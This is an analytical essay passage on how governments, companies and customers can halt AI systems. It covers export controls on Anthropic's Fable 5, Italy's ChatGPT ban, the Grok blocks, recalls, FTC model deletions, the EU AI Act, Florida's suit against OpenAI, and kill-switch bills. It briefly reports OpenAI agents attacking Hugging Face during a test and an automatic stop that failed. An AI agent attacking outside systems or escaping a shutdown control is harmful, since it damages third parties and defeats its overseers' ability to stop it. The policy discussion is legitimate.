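Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Kessler said that these letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

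Lawyers doubt that these rules cover the use of a model. A user sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they didn't already cover it.

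Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is not convinced by the government's possible reply that a foreign company might copy some of the technology by asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

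A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed the order while objecting to it.

The government's motives were harder to judge because it had already quarrelled with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge found that the government's measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then publicly celebrated the order against Fable 5. But Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning. The government may have been sincere, but customers couldn't check because the letter gave no details of the danger.

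### ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Asia

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at once, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data to train its models and didn't check whether users were children. Gartner overlooked this case when it called the Fable 5 order the first government action to block access to a live foundation model.

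In April, the authority published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used data, gave Europeans a way to object and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority had acted as abruptly as the Commerce Department later did, but it gave its reasons, made its conditions public and used a law that plainly covered personal data.

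The ban also let economists measure how a sudden shutdown affects productivity. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks. The recovery suggests that people can adapt quickly to losing a chatbot, although ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Companies that now run agents through all their systems would find it harder to adapt.

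In January 2026, governments acted against Grok because people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia used its laws on online content to block Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. The Philippines blocked it later that week. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations.

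On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The three Asian countries restored access over the following weeks after the companies gave them assurances. Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce such pictures in early February. But the blocks came within about two weeks of the outcry, and xAI changed a feature it had at first only put behind a paywall.

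The Asian blocks' contribution is hard to judge because authorities in larger markets were threatening action at the same time. A company loses little money from a national block if the country brings in little revenue. A block also cuts off everyone in the country from the harmless parts of the service, even when only one feature is at fault.

### Recalls and deleted models

US road-safety regulators can require a manufacturer to repair a dangerous car, and the manufacturer can often make the repair by sending new software. In August 2021, the regulators began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, after Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. It disagreed with the regulators' analysis but sent out an update with more warnings to keep drivers attentive.

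Drivers kept their cars and Autopilot, so the recall barely disrupted them. But the recall took more than two years, and regulators opened another investigation four months later because cars with the update had still crashed. When the danger is more urgent, the power to suspend a permit is a stronger tool. California used it against Cruise, suspending the company's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco crash.

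The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can seek the deletion of a model. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC said Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with customers' photos. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its face-recognition models and not to use such technology for security in its shops for five years. The FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

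Deletion removes the benefit a company gained from misusing people's data, which a fine may not do. But it is more a punishment than an emergency measure. Rite Aid, for example, had stopped using its system in 2020, before the deletion order. Deleting a frontier model would also be far more expensive than deleting a shop's face-recognition software, so a company would have more reason to fight the order for years.

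### Brussels and Florida

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

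The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can make its promises binding. This process works better than a secret letter when the risk is disputed, but it could be too slow for an agent that is already attacking other people's computers. The Commission's powers also concern models on the European market, so they are of little use against a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory in California.

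On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The request is part of the lawsuit he filed in June after a review of conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of the Florida State University shooting.

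Uthmeier builds much of his case on warnings from OpenAI's leaders. He quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Executives may stop giving such warnings if they expect them to be quoted in court.

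The legal claim is weaker than the quotations. Under the consumer-protection law that Uthmeier cites, a court order takes effect throughout Florida, but OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. He also has to connect harm to Florida's consumers with models that are not yet on sale. His request to keep minors off ChatGPT in Florida fits the law much better.

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules that apply to the whole industry. It decided for itself that training was safe to restart, and did so three days after Uthmeier's request. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* said a judge would decide on the request. In October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but did not report a ruling.

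| Route | Legal basis | Speed | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | Hours | Foreign nationals; in practice, every user | Fable 5 back after 19 days with a stricter filter |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Data protection law | A day or so | Users in Italy | Back after four weeks with privacy changes |
| National blocks on Grok, 2026 | Laws on online content | About two weeks from the outcry | Users in each country | Limits on editing pictures of real people |
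| Tesla's Autopilot recall, 2023 | Vehicle safety law | More than two years | About two million US cars | More warnings; a second investigation |
| FTC deletion orders | Consumer protection law | Often years | Models built or used unlawfully | Models deleted, by settlement |
| European Commission | AI Act | Depends on tests and talks | The EU market | Powers in force since August 2026 |
| Florida's request, 2026 | State consumer protection and other claims | Up to the judge | Possibly only Florida | OpenAI restarted training meanwhile |

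### Pressure without legal force

Some private companies can stop an AI service faster than a court can. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler went offline for about a month. A cloud company could similarly cut off an AI developer that rents its computers, although the largest developers use several cloud companies and would be harder to shut down this way.

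Cloud companies and app stores often have reasons not to act. Amazon profits when Anthropic grows, and it took its concern about Fable 5 to the government. App stores earn money from popular apps. During the Grok scandal, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both apps stayed available. A cloud company that competes with a developer it hosts could use a safety concern as an excuse to hurt its rival.

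Business customers can stop buying the system. A hospital that suspends an AI agent protects its own patients without interrupting service for other customers, and it can do so without the proof a court would require. If enough large customers do the same, the developer loses the revenue that made it reluctant to shut the system down.

Employees have the most influence when they object to a specific project. In 2018, after thousands of Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew it. Broader appeals have achieved less. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer announced a pause. The letter that more than a thousand AI company staff signed in July 2026 may have helped persuade executives to talk about slowing down,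 but the Hugging Face attack became public the same month and probably mattered more.

### Bills for an emergency shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

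According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, about one-ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

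The bill might not have applied to the events that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, using a model the company had not released. A newly launched model such as Fable 5 could also fall outside the bill, because it would have had no revenue in the previous year. Lawmakers could close both gaps by basing coverage on the cost of training alone and including test incidents that spread to outside systems.

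John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a milder bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave control of the switch with the companies. Stan reports that another Republican senator, Rand Paul, blocked it in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. A law requiring a tested switch would be useful even if no official could order its use, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September when the company needed it.

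In late November, Lieu's bill was still in a House committee, and he wanted a vote before the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Donald Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they did. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

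Some Republicans may agree, since Moran sponsors the bill and Kennedy wrote his own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for several kinds of AI rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Business leaders are also divided. Lau and colleagues report that one group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

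### Should governments have this power?

A company deciding whether to stop its own system has a conflict of interest, while a government can consider everyone's losses. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives can't police themselves, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute warns that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Days before the Fable 5 order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

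Officials have their own biases. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but will rarely notice the benefits lost in a needless shutdown. Officials can also use a safety power to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. Trump sees AI as driving the stock market, so his administration might hesitate to stop the systems that earn the most money. After the Fable 5 order, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow a process that is officially voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

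An outside order is most useful if it comes quickly and is short. In the earlier invented example, counting everyone's losses, ten days offline cost $55 million, while ten days in service carry an expected harm of $50 million. Suppose the true chance of an accident over those ten days is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and two days of tests would show which. Two days offline cost $11 million. If the tests show a 9% chance, the system stays off for the other eight days, at a total cost of $55 million. If they show 1%, it returns to service for those eight days with an expected harm of $8 million, for a total of $19 million. The average is $37 million, so a two-day stop for tests is better than either keeping the system running or withdrawing it for the full ten days.

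That advantage disappears if the order stays in force after the tests are finished. A law could make an emergency order expire after a few days unless a court or an independent agency renews it, and require officials to give the company their evidence in writing. The law could also require officials to choose the mildest measure that works and apply the same standard to rivals with the same weakness. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 order would not have met that last requirement, because competing models that could do the same things stayed on sale.

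Even a well-designed power to force a shutdown works only if officials know about the danger. No government could have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack on Hugging Face in time unless the company had reported the earlier warning signs.
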